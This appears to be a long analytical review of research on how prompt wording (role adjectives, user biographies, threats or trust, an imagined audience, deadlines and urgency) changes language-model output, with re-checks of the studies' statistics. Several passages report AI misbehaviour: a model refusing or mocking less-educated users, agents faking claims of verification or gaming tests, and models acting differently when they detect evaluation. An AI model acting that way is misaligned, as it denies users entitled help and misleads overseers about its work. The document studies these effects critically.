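Zhou and Ackerman ran the cleanest test of an implied standard by changing one adjective in the role. Their prompts for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations ended with either "You are a world-class essayist" or "You are a skilled essayist", with the job title adapted to the task. Both versions gave the same subject and promised the same reward for winning.

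Judges preferred the "world-class" text in 61.2% of comparisons that had a winner (95% interval 57.1 to 65.7). The rate was highest for essays (74.4%), followed by grant abstracts (60.8%), incident reports (55.1%) and translations (54.4%), and the intervals for the last two include 50%. Of the 28 combinations of model and task, 10 showed a reliable gain after correction for multiple tests, compared with 25 for the direct effort instruction.

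Every version included a role, so "world-class" may have improved the texts or "skilled" may have made them worse. A model could reasonably take "skilled" as a request for competent but ordinary work.

It is also unclear why the judges preferred the "world-class" essays. Of the features measured, only the use of rare words both changed noticeably and was associated with the judges' preferences. The "world-class" essays used about 7 more rare words per 1,000. Multiplying that increase by its association with the judges' scores, as with length in the effort experiment, suggests that rare words account for only about 5% to 10% of the essays' advantage. The rest may come from many small improvements, as Zhou and Ackerman suggest, or from qualities they didn't measure. Length is a less likely explanation here than in the effort experiment, because the role didn't make the essays much longer.

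None of this shows that the model checked more. More care in an incident report should produce a more precise timeline or root cause, but no quality measured in those reports met the paper's criteria.

### Why roles move writing more than facts

A role can affect every word choice in an essay, because an essay has thousands of acceptable versions. But a factual question usually has one right answer, and the role doesn't contain it. For example, if a model never learned where the biologist Jürgen Aschoff studied medicine, telling it that it is a world-class historian won't help it name the university.

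Judges can also reward improvements that require no new knowledge or checking. Hu and colleagues give the example of an email asking a supervisor for feedback on a financial report. When given a writing role, the model added a subject line and a list of three points to comment on, and the email's score rose from 7 to 9. In their mathematics example, about the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice, Mistral gave the right answer without a role but miscounted the outcomes with one. Its score fell from 9 to 1.5 despite the professional tone.

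Accuracy also doesn't measure improvements that leave the final answer unchanged, so effects are easier to detect in writing tasks. But judges see only the finished text, not the checks behind it, which makes writing less useful than accuracy for measuring care.

### When the user says who they are

A fact about the user could also affect how good an answer seems to need to be. Someone who writes "I'm new to Python" may seem likely to accept a weaker answer, or less likely to notice a mistake.

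In an early test, *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) put short user biographies before multiple-choice questions, varying the user's education, English proficiency and country. GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3-8B answered 817 TruthfulQA questions and 1,000 school science exam questions.

On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than when they were given no user biography. On the science questions, Claude did significantly worse for less educated users, while GPT-4's small losses were not significant. Accuracy generally dropped most for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers. Among highly educated users, country made essentially no difference to GPT-4 or Llama, but Claude did worse for users from Iran.

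Refusals explain some of Claude's drop in accuracy. It declined to answer non-native speakers with less education almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography. A refusal can't count as correct, so this difference alone could lower accuracy by up to 7 points. In one refusal, Claude described the terminology as too technical for someone from a small village, although it answered the same question correctly for other users.

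Some replies suggest a different kind of failure, in which the model plays the person in the biography instead of answering that person. Poole-Dayan and colleagues classed many of Claude's refusals to less educated users as condescending or mocking, and one response they quote contains the stage direction "speaks in simple, broken English". If the model was playing the user, it treated a fact about the user as a role prompt, and part of the loss may resemble the loss seen when a prompt calls the model itself uneducated. The researchers acknowledge that their machine-written biographies were caricatures, which would make this confusion more likely.

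These models are now old. In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) later tested six models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1, on five sets of factual questions. For example, a question about Aschoff's university might come from a doctoral student who studies biological rhythms, which fits the question, or from an aspiring shipbroker, which does not. The researchers expected fitting descriptions to make little difference, and included unrelated ones to test whether a mismatch would affect the answers. They report that facts about the user can make a model's factual answers less reliable.

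Some of the loss in the 2024 results may come from a mismatch between the person and the question rather than from low education, since a villager with little schooling is unlikely to ask about nuclear power. A tester could separate the two effects by comparing a novice and an expert who are both interested in the same subject.

An answer can be simpler without being worse. Akpinar and colleagues hold that the wording and complexity of an answer may suit the user but its facts should stay the same, and they scored the two separately. Simpler wording can't explain the multiple-choice results, because the correct option is the same for everyone. In open-ended answers, the difference between a simpler answer and a worse one is easier to miss. If the developer says that she is new to Python, a good reply might explain in plain words why the program skips the last day of the month and then give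 the same repair that an expert would get. A reply whose repair works only for 31-day months, because that is easier to explain, is a worse answer, however friendly it sounds. To tell the two apart, she can ask for the repair with and without saying that she is new to Python, run the same tests on both repairs, and judge the explanations separately.

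## Trust, threats and being watched

Besides saying who she is, the developer can threaten the model, say that she trusts it, or mention that somebody is watching.

The best-known advocate of threats is Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google. In an on-stage interview in Miami in May 2025, he said that "all models tend to do better if you threaten them" and gave physical violence as an example, according to The Singju Post's *Transcript of Sergey Brin's Interview at All-In Live from Miami*. He didn't specify a task or a measure of "better", so his claim is hard to test. On benchmark questions, at least, Joshi and colleagues found no meaningful difference between threats and praise.

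Users of coding agents have turned threats into reusable prompts. One collection, tanweai's *pua*, had more than 13,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub when WUJI wrote about it. PUA stands for "pick-up artist", which in Chinese internet slang has come to mean emotional manipulation at work. The prompts imitate harsh performance reviews at large technology companies. In Claude Code, a script adds more pressure after each failed command.

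WUJI wrote a rival prompt called NoPUA, which replaces the threats with trust and quotations from the *Dao De Jing*. The table compares it with the fear-based prompt. The NoPUA lines come from Tessl's registry copy, *nopua*, which seems slightly newer than the version WUJI tested.

| Failure | Fear-based wording | Trusting wording | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | "The agent next door solved this in one try." | "I've been looking from one angle." | Switch to a fundamentally different approach |
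| 3rd | "What's your underlying logic?" | "I'm spinning in details." | Search, read the source code, form three hypotheses |
| 4th | "3.25. This is meant to motivate you." (a poor performance grade) | "All my assumptions might be wrong." | Complete a seven-point checklist |
| 5th | "Other models can solve this." | "This exceeds what I can handle now." | Fear: "desperation mode". Trust: build a minimal example, try different tools, or write a handover |

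Up to the fourth failure, the two prompts demand nearly the same work, as the trust project acknowledges. GitPedia's *Nopua* (2026), a copy of the project's introductory page, accepts that the fear-based method works and objects only to the fear. A fair comparison of trust and fear would therefore keep the method fixed and change only the emotional wording, which WUJI's experiments didn't do.

### Two studies of debugging

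In the first study, Claude Sonnet 4 worked on nine tasks drawn from real bugs in one program, which reads scanned text and uses it to train a model. Six tasks described a symptom and asked for a repair, and the other three asked for a review of a module. Claude did every task twice in separate sessions, once with only the task description and once with NoPUA also loaded.

The main outcome was the number of hidden issues the agent found, meaning problems the task description hadn't mentioned. The agent found 51 with NoPUA and 32 without it, and took 42 investigative steps compared with 23. The relative gain in hidden issues was larger in the review tasks (21 against 12) than in the debugging tasks (30 against 20). The agent also explained the cause of the problem in all nine tasks with NoPUA and in none without it, and went beyond the request in all nine compared with two.

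The second study added a fear condition, with lines such as "Passive = fired" and "Deliver excellence or be replaced." WUJI ran all nine tasks five times under each of the three conditions, for 135 sessions. Each figure below is the average total for a nine-task run, followed by the standard deviation between runs.

| Measure | No framing | Trust | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigative steps | 27.6 ± 9.5 | 48.0 ± 11.8 | 30.8 ± 5.2 |
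| Hidden issues | 38.6 ± 4.9 | 48.2 ± 3.4 | 42.4 ± 8.0 |
| Issues named in the task | 30.4 ± 2.5 | 34.8 ± 4.1 | 31.4 ± 3.0 |

WUJI concludes that trust makes an agent dig deeper and that fear is "motivationally inert".

### Counts that don't agree

The paper reports that the agent found 33 issues in total with the trusting prompt, NoPUA, in the first study, including hidden ones. But there were 51 hidden issues, which is more than the supposed total. The most likely explanation is that the column labelled "total" counts only the issues named in the task. If so, the agent found 84 issues with NoPUA and 71 without it, close to the 83 and 69 in the second study.

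This matters for the paper's central claim that trust makes an agent trade breadth for depth. In the first study, the agent with NoPUA found fewer of the issues named in the task, 33 against 39. In the second, it found more of them, 34.8 against 30.4, as well as more hidden ones. The trade-off didn't replicate, but in both studies the agent with the longer prompt found more.

The significance tests have errors too. WUJI used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which works like this for nine tasks:

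1. Subtract the baseline count from the NoPUA count in each task.
2. Drop any task where the difference is zero.
3. Rank the remaining differences by size, ignoring their signs.
4. Add up the ranks of the differences that favour NoPUA. The sum is W.

For investigative steps, the paper reports W = 45 and a two-tailed p-value of 0.002. W is correct, because all nine tasks favoured NoPUA and 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45, but the p-value is one-sided. If the NoPUA prompt had no effect, all nine differences would favour it with probability 1/2⁹, or about 0.002. A two-sided test also counts the case where all nine go against it, which doubles the p-value to about 0.004.

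For hidden issues, W can't be 45, because the paper's table shows a tie in the sixth task, with five hidden issues under each condition. Without that task, W is 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36, and the two-sided p-value is 2/2⁸, or about 0.008. Both results stay significant after these corrections, so the errors alone don't invalidate the study, but they make it unclear which counts WUJI analysed.

The project's introductory page lists hidden issues task by task, with numbers that differ from those in the paper's table and include no tie. They give W = 45 and an effect size (the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences) of 2.29, almost exactly the 2.28 in the paper, whereas the paper's table gives 1.81. It looks as if WUJI ran the tests on one version of the counts and printed another.

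The baseline count of hidden issues also varies between two write-ups of the same experiment. It is 32 in the paper, but on the introductory page the rows add up to 31 and the summary gives 25. The count for the trusting prompt is always 51, so the increase in hidden bugs is 59% with the paper's baseline and 104% with the summary's. The project advertises the larger figure. The page also names a different model from the paper, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Because the baseline varies by as much as seven issues, a gain of 19 is less solid than its p-value makes it look.

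The sixth task is also the paper's showcase. According to the text, the agent without NoPUA looked at one file and stopped, while the agent with NoPUA traced the fault upstream and found five hidden issues that the other had missed. But the table lists five hidden issues found by the agent without NoPUA in that task. These could be five different issues, but that would be surprising for an agent that stopped after one file.

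The prompt's author also decided what counted as a separate issue, which is a matter of judgement. WUJI acknowledges this and says that no second person checked the classification. It adds that the sessions in the first study were manual and involved "interactive probing", so the author may have influenced the agent as well as the scores. In the second study, which ran automatically, the gain in hidden issues was 25%, compared with 59% in the first.

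No independent reviewer confirmed that the hidden issues were real or serious, and an agent that lists more problems may simply raise more false alarms. The paper also doesn't report how many of the original bugs the agent fixed, which the developer with the billing program would want to know first.

### What five runs can show about fear

To compare the fear prompt with no framing, WUJI paired each of the five runs in one condition with a run in the other and applied the Wilcoxon test again. With five pairs, the test's smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2⁵ = 0.0625, so the result could not have been significant at the 5% level, no matter how many more issues the agent found with the fear prompt. The pairing was also arbitrary, because the runs were independent.

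On average, the agent found 3.8 more hidden issues with the fear prompt than without any framing, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6 fewer to about 14 more. The gain from the trusting prompt, NoPUA, was 9.6, well inside that range. The data are therefore consistent with the fear prompt having no effect or working as well as NoPUA.

The agent took significantly more investigative steps with the trusting prompt than with the fear prompt (p = 0.010), but the difference in hidden issues found was not significant (p = 0.249). The Mann–Whitney test for investigative steps compares every run of one condition with every run of the other, and the agent took more steps with the trusting prompt in all 25 pairs. When the trusting prompt was compared with no framing, the agent found more hidden issues with the trusting prompt in 24 of 25 pairs.

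WUJI also gives p = 0.008 for the difference in steps between trust and no framing. That p-value comes from a test of all three groups together, which shows only that some group differs from another. The difference is probably real, given averages of 48.0 and 27.6, but the paper reports no test of that pair alone.

The agent did slightly more on every measure with the fear prompt than with none. This counts against one of WUJI's explanations for the failure of fear, which is that fear narrows attention, as stress does in people. Narrower attention should have made the agent do less, or at least find fewer hidden issues. The introductory page also claims that fear makes models hide their uncertainty and skip verification, but neither study compared those behaviors under fear.

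### Separating trust from the method

NoPUA mixes trust with method, as WUJI acknowledges. This is a bigger problem than most such mixtures because the prompt includes instructions to do what the study counts. Tessl's copy includes instructions to look for similar bugs after finding one, and to check Y and Z after the user says to look at X. An agent that follows these instructions will report more hidden issues with or without the statements of trust.

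The prompt's five-step method, meant for use after a failure, points the same way:

1. Stop, list the approaches tried so far, and find what they have in common.
2. Read the error word by word, search for it, read the original source, check every assumption with tools, and then try the opposite assumption.
3. Ask whether the new idea merely varies an old one.
4. Try something fundamentally different, with a clear test of whether it worked.
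5. Work out what solved the problem, then look for related ones.

None of these steps depends on emotion. The paper says the fear condition demanded that the agent exhaust all options and take initiative, but mentions no comparable method in that condition. So the experiment compared trust plus a detailed method with fear plus general demands. WUJI partly agrees, stating at one point that "structure produces rigor".

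The fear-based collection does contain a method, and its benchmark looks similar to WUJI's. Claude Opus 4.6 did nine tasks with the collection and nine without it. tanweai reports that the agent found 50% more hidden issues and did 65% more verification with the collection, but the increases in the detailed results are smaller. Total steps rose from 80 to 107, and problems found in the three review tasks rose from 14 to 19. The nine tasks took about 40% longer. The agent passed every task in both conditions, so the collection had no benefit for someone who only wanted the bug fixed.

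That benchmark has one run per condition, and it comes from the people who promote the prompt. Still, two projects with opposite theories of motivation both report that their prompt makes an agent investigate further than it does with no prompt. The method they share explains both results more simply than either theory does. In one of tanweai's own examples, an agent kept guessing why a server wouldn't load until the user triggered the fear prompt, and the prompt's checklist then led it to a log folder it had never opened. This example fits the simpler explanation because reading the log would have helped whatever the prompt's tone.

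*Trust Over Fear* shows only that NoPUA as a whole got one model to take more steps and list more problems in one program. The difference in steps is large and appears in both studies. No one seems to have independently replicated the result yet, and the data contain no evidence that trust caused the gain.

To isolate trust, an experimenter could cross the emotional wording with the method, which makes six conditions:

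| | No emotion | Trust | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the method | The task and a neutral remark | The task and "I trust your judgement" | The task and "If you fail, a better model will replace you" |
| With the method | The task, the five steps and a neutral remark | The task, the five steps and the expression of trust | The task, the five steps and the threat |

If only the method matters, results will differ between the two rows but not across the three columns. If trust helps by itself, results will be better in the middle column than in the left one in both rows. WUJI suggests that trust makes the method effective, in which case trust should help more in the bottom row than in the top one.

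Five runs per condition would be too few. In WUJI's second study, the agent found 5.8 more hidden issues with the trusting prompt than with the fear prompt. If results varied as much between runs as they did there, the experimenter would need about 18 runs with each prompt for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size (7.85 × (3.4² + 8.0²) / 5.8²). Detecting that trust adds 5.8 more issues in one row than in the other would take roughly twice as many runs per condition. The experimenter would also need several programs and blind scoring, and the scorers should count an issue only if they can reproduce it.

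The fear-based collection already has an encouragement mode, which tanweai describes as "same rules, opposite vibes", so giving a model the same bugs in both modes would be an easy first test.

### An imagined audience

People often work harder when someone watches them, which psychologists call social facilitation. *Let My Crush See Me*, a 2026 workshop paper by Udandarao, tested whether a similar cue affects a language model by telling Llama 3.1-70B, "Your crush is secretly watching how you answer." The sentence implies an audience without stating any stakes.

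The model answered questions from five benchmarks at temperature 0. It got 50 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, 20 science questions from ARC-Challenge, and the complete sets for three tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-Bench tasks. There were five prompts:

- The neutral prompt just asked the model to answer the question.
- The light audience prompt added the sentence about the crush and asked for the model's "best possible effort".
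- The step-by-step prompt said "Think step by step."
- The strong audience prompt called the model exceptionally capable and said that the crush would be impressed only by its highest effort and precision.
- The combined prompt kept the flattery and the crush, demanded flawless and highly detailed reasoning, and told the model to think step by step.

| Accuracy (%) | Neutral | Light audience | Step by step | Strong audience | Combined |
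|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 54.0 | 68.0 | 58.0 | 54.0 | 22.0 |
| Science questions | 5.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| True-or-false logic | 87.6 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Judging causes | 74.3 | 60.4 | 52.9 | 54.0 | 46.0 |
| Working out dates | 84.8 | 87.6 | 75.6 | 71.2 | 54.0 |

Udandarao stresses that the light audience prompt beat the neutral one on four of the five tasks, with gains of 14 points in mathematics and 12 in logic. But the gain in mathematics amounts to seven questions, with 34 right instead of 27. Even in a paired test, that difference would be significant only if the model lost at most one question under the audience prompt that it got right under the neutral one. The gain in science is one question.

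The gain in logic and the loss on judging causes are both too large to be chance. The step-by-step prompt did just as well in logic without mentioning an audience, so the model didn't need that mention to get those questions right. Udandarao discusses the loss as a failure of step-by-step prompts, but the light audience prompt also lowered the model's score on judging causes by 14 points. Over all five tasks, the model got 617 of 757 questions right with the light audience prompt and 598 with the neutral one, a difference of 2.5 points.

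The scoring program may also have been faulty. Guessing among four options would get about 25% of the science questions right, but the model got only 5% to 10%. Its mathematics score of 54% is also very low for a model of this kind. Zhao and colleagues' models, including the closely related Llama 3.3-70B, got at least 94% on the same benchmark. Udandarao's program looked for the mathematics answer in a special box, but none of the five prompts asked for one, so a change of layout alone may have changed the scores.

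One printed example does show a real mistake. With the neutral prompt, the model worked out that a robe takes two bolts of blue fibre and one of white, but gave the total as two. With the light audience prompt, it answered three. More care would prevent this kind of slip, but one example can't show how often it happened.

Even a reliable gain couldn't be attributed to the audience alone, because the light audience prompt also asks for the model's best effort. It would be easy to separate the two effects by testing the mention of the crush and the request for effort in different prompts.

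The combined prompt did much worse than the step-by-step prompt, with accuracy falling from 58% to 22% in mathematics and from 75.6% to 54% on dates. Udandarao suspects that the instructions conflict. Another possibility is that the demand for "highly detailed" reasoning produced long replies that hit the length limit or put the answer where the program didn't look for it. The flattery and the demand for flawless reasoning were added together to the step-by-step instruction, so we can't tell from this experiment which of them lowered accuracy. The experiment also doesn't show that an audience and step-by-step reasoning interfere with each other, because no prompt combined just those two.

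### Work that someone will check

"My manager will read everything you do" tells the model to expect a review, while a mention of a crush looking on does not. A sensible worker who expects a review runs the tests first. Udandarao scored only final answers, so the results don't show whether a model also puts more effort into checking its work.

The nearest evidence comes from coding agents. Under one of tanweai's rules, an agent may not claim to be done without showing the output that proves it. This rule may account for much of the reported 65% rise in verification, but it is an instruction to verify, whereas a notice of review leaves the model to decide how to respond. An agent also needs the right tools to follow such an instruction. NoPUA includes one too, but the agent hardly verified anything in WUJI's first study. According to the paper, the agent had read access to the code, so it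 may have had no way to run anything.

A model that expects a reviewer could also make its work look better checked than it is. It might write "I have verified all edge cases" without running anything, or run one easy test and paste the output where the manager will see it. If the notice of review makes the task look like an evaluation of the model, the effect may be hard to predict. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) found in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* that models can behave differently when they recognise an evaluation, and that the direction of the change varies by model.

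The developer could use her own bugs to measure the effect of a review. Her coding agent logs every command, so she can count the tests it actually ran with and without the sentence about her manager. She can also check whether those tests covered months of different lengths. She should then run her own tests, which the agent has never seen, to catch test gaming.

She also has to word the notice carefully. If the agent reads "Our testers will try the last day of every month," it learns which cases matter as well as that its work will be reviewed. If it then tests February, the hint may be the reason, rather than the prospect of review. She can control for this with a sentence that names the same dates but doesn't mention testers.

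## Deadlines, urgency and the belief that room is running out

Unlike trust or an imagined audience, a deadline can be real, and then it limits the work whether or not the prompt mentions it. People use "time pressure" for four different things:

- A claimed deadline is a sentence such as "You have five minutes" with no timer behind it. Nothing happens to a model that ignores it.
- A real limit discards or replaces late work, even if nobody told the model about it.
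- An urgency cue, such as "Please hurry", names no time at all.
- A model's own estimate of how much it may still write can make it wrap up early, and the estimate can be wrong.

(A demand that the repaired program run impossibly fast is something else again, because it limits the program and not the work on it.)

Whether cutting corners is careless depends on whether the limit is real or only claimed. An agent that skips its tests because of a claimed deadline loses the checks and gains nothing, but one that insists on running every test under a real limit may not deliver a repair. The model often can't tell which kind of limit it faces, because it has no clock unless the application provides one.

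### Urgent wording on exam questions

In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) gave six open models 2,017 questions from three sets: OpenBookQA (common sense), GSM8K (school mathematics) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). The normal prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and an answer. The urgent prompt added a line chosen at random from a pool, such as "I'm in a big hurry right now. Please give me the answer quickly!!!", but no time limit was enforced. Each model answered every question five times under each prompt.

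The table shows how accuracy (in percentage points) and the number of tokens changed under the urgent prompt.

| Model | Common sense | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | −0.4; tokens +0.9% | −0.3; tokens −8.9% | +0.2; tokens −1.7% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | +0.9; tokens −8.4% | −0.2; tokens −4.9% | +0.4; tokens −7.8% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | −0.2; tokens −10.4% | −0.1; tokens −6.5% | +0.3; tokens −6.7% |
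| Qwen 2.5-72B | −0.2; tokens −20.7% | −0.1; tokens −11.4% | +3.9; tokens −8.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | +0.1; tokens −12.9% | +0.9; tokens −5.0% | +4.2; tokens −0.8% |
| QwQ-32B | +0.4; tokens −12.3% | +0.4; tokens −13.7% | +2.9; tokens −7.5% |

The models wrote less in 17 of the 18 combinations, and on the two easier sets accuracy moved by less than a point. On the science questions it rose in all six models. (The paper says five, but it seems to have swapped the two changes for the smaller Llama.)

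Wang and colleagues report their largest science gains as 12.2% and 8.2%, which are relative gains equal to 4.2 and 3.9 percentage points. The set has only 198 questions. If about half the variance in scores comes from differences between questions, as Joshi and colleagues found in their data, the standard error of each difference is about 1.6 points. Each of the two gains would then be significant if tested alone, but barely, if at all, after correcting for the six models tested. The data are good evidence that urgent wording did no harm here, but weak evidence that it helped.

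The paper's explanation for the gains is that urgency makes a model reason more efficiently and keeps it from overthinking. The token counts don't fit this explanation very well. DeepSeek's model had the largest gain but shortened its answers by only 0.8%, while Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.3-70B shortened theirs by 7% to 8% and gained less than half a point.

The DeepSeek model's baseline is also suspiciously low. The model is Llama 3.3-70B with extra training in reasoning, yet under the normal prompt it got 33.8% of the science questions right, while the plain Llama got 49.0%. Perhaps some of its responses, which averaged about 5,100 tokens, hit a length limit or lacked a final answer that the scoring program could read. If so, the urgent sentence may only have helped the model finish a few more responses with a readable answer.

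### Less care or less waste

Writing less did not lower accuracy on average, but the missing text may still have been useful. A check that catches one mistake in 300 answers could disappear without visibly changing accuracy in this experiment, but a company that sends out thousands of invoices would notice the loss. Some of the missing text may also have been explanation, which doesn't raise the score but which a reader may need to understand the answer.

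To tell whether urgency reduces care or only waste, researchers would have to sort the text that disappears under urgency into repetition, explanation and checks. Testing problems where the obvious first answer is wrong would also help, because skipping a check on those lowers accuracy. If models under urgency stay as accurate even on those problems, "less waste" describes the change better than "less care".

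The urgent sentences may also work simply as requests for a short answer, a possibility Wang and colleagues discuss. A matched control such as "Please keep your answer short" would show whether urgency has any additional effect.

### Limits that run down while the model writes

Models associate longer text with more time. Wang and colleagues showed the same six models two chatbot replies of very different lengths and asked which had taken longer to generate. Without any hint, the models were right 67% to 92% of the time.

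The four models without special training in reasoning seem to apply little more than a rule of thumb that longer replies take more time. When a log showed that the longer reply had taken less time, and the prompt also gave the token counts, they answered correctly in only 13% to 49% of cases. The two reasoning models followed the log and answered correctly at least 94% of the time.

In a game called BombRush, an agent moves one square at a time across a grid towards a hidden bomb, and the time left on the fuse falls as it writes its reasoning, for example by 5 seconds for every 500 tokens. Before each move it sees how many seconds remain. Llama 3.3-70B and QwQ-32B wrote less per move as time ran out. Both kept a steady length in a version with a treasure and no fuse, so easier later moves alone don't explain the drop. Qwen 2.5-72B was brief throughout. DeepSeek's model reasoned less after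 the first move even when it was hunting treasure, though the cut was larger with a bomb.

BombRush agents always knew the time, but *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) tested models that had to keep track of the time themselves. Two copies of a model played a hiring manager and a job candidate bargaining over seven issues, including salary, location and holidays. Each had a private table that gave points for every option. They had 240, 300 or 360 seconds to negotiate. Each message used up time as if spoken at 150 words per minute, and the agents knew this rule.

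The main model was GPT-5.1-chat-latest, which powered ChatGPT at the time. The table shows the share of negotiations that ended in a deal, with 100 negotiations per cell.

| What the agents knew about the time | 240 s | 300 s | 360 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| The total limit, stated once | 0% | 1% | 11% |
| The limit, plus the seconds left at every turn | 8% | 33% | 56% |

In another condition, the agents got no countdown. Each incoming message instead began with "Deadline approaching--act with urgency." This vague cue led to more deals than the countdown did. Its lead was significant at 360 seconds (p < 0.001) and over the three limits together. (The paper gives the cue's rates only as a chart.)

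With a limit of five to nine messages, the agents reached a deal in 98% to 100% of negotiations, so a lack of bargaining skill doesn't explain their failures under a time limit. When the time limit was stated once, they kept bargaining until it ran out and closed 4% of the deals, although they exchanged 6.7 messages on average, which should have been enough.

### Why a vague cue beat an exact countdown

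Sehgal and colleagues think the agents had more trouble using the time to make a decision than knowing what it was. With the countdown, a message averaged 87 words, or about 35 seconds of speech. An agent that reads "60 seconds left" therefore doesn't have time for a counter-offer and a reply of normal length, so it should accept any decent offer at once. It has to work this out by arithmetic and then change its strategy. The cue states what to do, so the agent doesn't need to do the arithmetic.

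The cue may also lead at 360 seconds because its pressure starts earlier. With the cue, the model reads from the first reply that a deadline is approaching, when more than 300 seconds may remain. A countdown shows plenty of time at that point, and with a longer limit it does so for longer. If this explanation is right, the cue worked partly because it was misleading early on. Researchers could test this by showing the cue only in the last minute, or by using a version that says "act with urgency" without mentioning a deadline.

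A follow-up stated the time limit once and tested two other additions. One repeated the total limit at every turn. The other told the agents to estimate the remaining time from the number of words so far, at 2.5 words per second. The figures are deal rates across all three limits, with 300 negotiations per cell.

| Addition | Model | Limit stated once | With the addition | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
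| Limit repeated | GPT-4.1 | 40.0% | 47.3% | 68.0% |
| Limit repeated | GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 2.3% | 6.7% | 23.0% |
| Limit repeated | GPT-5-mini | 19.0% | 16.3% | 28.0% |
| Own estimate | GPT-4.1 | 43.3% | 55.7% | 70.3% |
| Own estimate | GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 1.7% | 35.7% | 23.7% |
| Own estimate | GPT-5-mini | 16.3% | 14.3% | 35.3% |

Repeating the time limit helped much less than the countdown, so the countdown does more than remind the model that a deadline exists. GPT-5.1-chat-latest did better with its own estimate of the time than with the true time. It evidently could keep track of time, but didn't do so, or didn't act on it, until someone told it to.

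The instruction did not help GPT-5-mini. Without the speaking delay, the model closed 95% to 98% of deals when told the time limit once, but only 21% to 60% when it also had to estimate the time, possibly because the clock kept running while it was making the estimate.

The benefit of a countdown also varied between models. Five of ten model configurations closed significantly more deals with one after correction for multiple tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 closed almost none under any condition, so its results are weak evidence about the countdown's effect.

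### Whether the extra deals were good ones

An agent can reach a deal faster by giving in. Sehgal and colleagues measured the value of offers by adding up the points both sides would get. For GPT-5.1-chat-latest, final offers averaged 19,476 points with the limit stated once and 19,454 with the countdown, which is no real difference. The best possible contract, according to the two points tables, was worth 23,800.

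The agents made similar offers under both conditions but accepted them more readily with the countdown. When offers were worth the same to the agent receiving them, the odds of acceptance were more than six times higher with the countdown. Accepting more readily seems a sensible response to a deadline, because the two sides' outside options were worth only 9,000 points combined.

However, these averages cover the offers in all negotiations, including those that failed. Only 12 negotiations with the limit stated once ended in a deal, too few for a useful comparison of terms. For the urgency cue, the paper reports how often agents agreed but not on what terms. So although agents reached more deals with the cue, the terms may have been worse.

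Pressure can lower the value of offers even when it doesn't change how often the two sides reach a deal. When Qwen3-8B ran without reasoning, its deal rate stayed at about 32% under the countdown, but the average value of the final offer fell from 9,108 to 6,457 points, which is less than the two sides could have got by walking away.

### When a good answer arrives too late

In the negotiations, time ran out because agents talked for too long. Barazandeh and colleagues studied a stricter case, a simulated laboratory in which a model must accept or reject a sample before a deadline. If it answers late, the software rejects the sample. Accepting a good sample scores 1, accepting a bad one scores −1 and rejecting scores 0, apart from tiny handling penalties. A late answer therefore adds nothing, however good it is, and neither does an on-time "reject", because the software would have rejected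 the sample anyway.

Suppose ten samples arrive. Six have a 10% chance of being good, so a model should reject them. The other four have a 90% chance, so accepting one has an expected value of

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8.

A careful model makes the right choice on all ten samples, so its answers are worth 4 × 0.8 / 10 = 0.32 per sample on average, ignoring the deadline. It rejects the six poor samples quickly but takes too long on the four promising ones and misses the deadline. It therefore delivers nothing, because every answer that arrived in time was a rejection. Since 60% of its answers are on time, a manager might wrongly expect it to deliver 0.6 × 0.32 = 0.192 per sample. A hasty model that recognises only one of the four promising samples, but always answers in time, delivers 0.8 / 10 = 0.08 per sample.

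The manager's mistake was to multiply two averages that aren't independent. If t is the share of valid answers that arrive on time, and v is the average gain over the software's default action, then with all answers valid

overestimate = t × (1 − t) × (v of late answers − v of punctual answers).

In the example this is 0.6 × 0.4 × (0.8 − 0) = 0.192, the whole of the expected gain.

The same thing happened, less drastically, with Claude Haiku 5.5 reasoning at its low effort setting, on 1,200 simulated samples with a deadline of 2.1 seconds. The 45% of answers that were on time gained 0.05 on average, and the late ones gained 0.25. Of the on-time answers, 96% contained no reasoning tokens. Answers with more than 400 reasoning tokens gained 0.53, but all of them were late. The deadline therefore discarded many of the answers on which the model had reasoned longest. These results don't show that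 long reasoning caused the gains, because the samples weren't equally difficult.

### How much effort a deadline allows

Effort in this study is a setting in the request to the model, not a phrase in the prompt. The fast setting switches reasoning off. The low, medium and high settings let the model decide how long to reason, with a different target for each. In one test with no deadline on the answers, Barazandeh and colleagues measured the value lost by not making the best possible choice. Haiku lost 0.268 per decision at the fast setting and 0.057 at low effort. Medium and high effort did not detectably reduce the loss further.

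Answers took longer at high effort. The slowest 1% took at least 8.6 seconds at low effort and at least 14.2 at high effort, and the share that arrived within 10 seconds fell from 99.8% to 91.1%. With a real limit of 10 seconds, high effort would have lost nearly 9% of the answers without measurably improving the rest. This resembles the trade-off that Nolasque and colleagues found with small token budgets.

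On a second task, Haiku had to diagnose equipment faults from six yes-or-no sensor readings. Low effort beat fast mode by 3.65 points per decision (98.75% interval 2.43 to 4.86). The points come from a payoff table. For example, accepting a result earns 10 points if nothing went wrong and loses 24 if there was a spill, while rejecting it scores 0. On this scale 3.65 is a large gain, but it isn't a percentage and can't be compared with the scores for samples.

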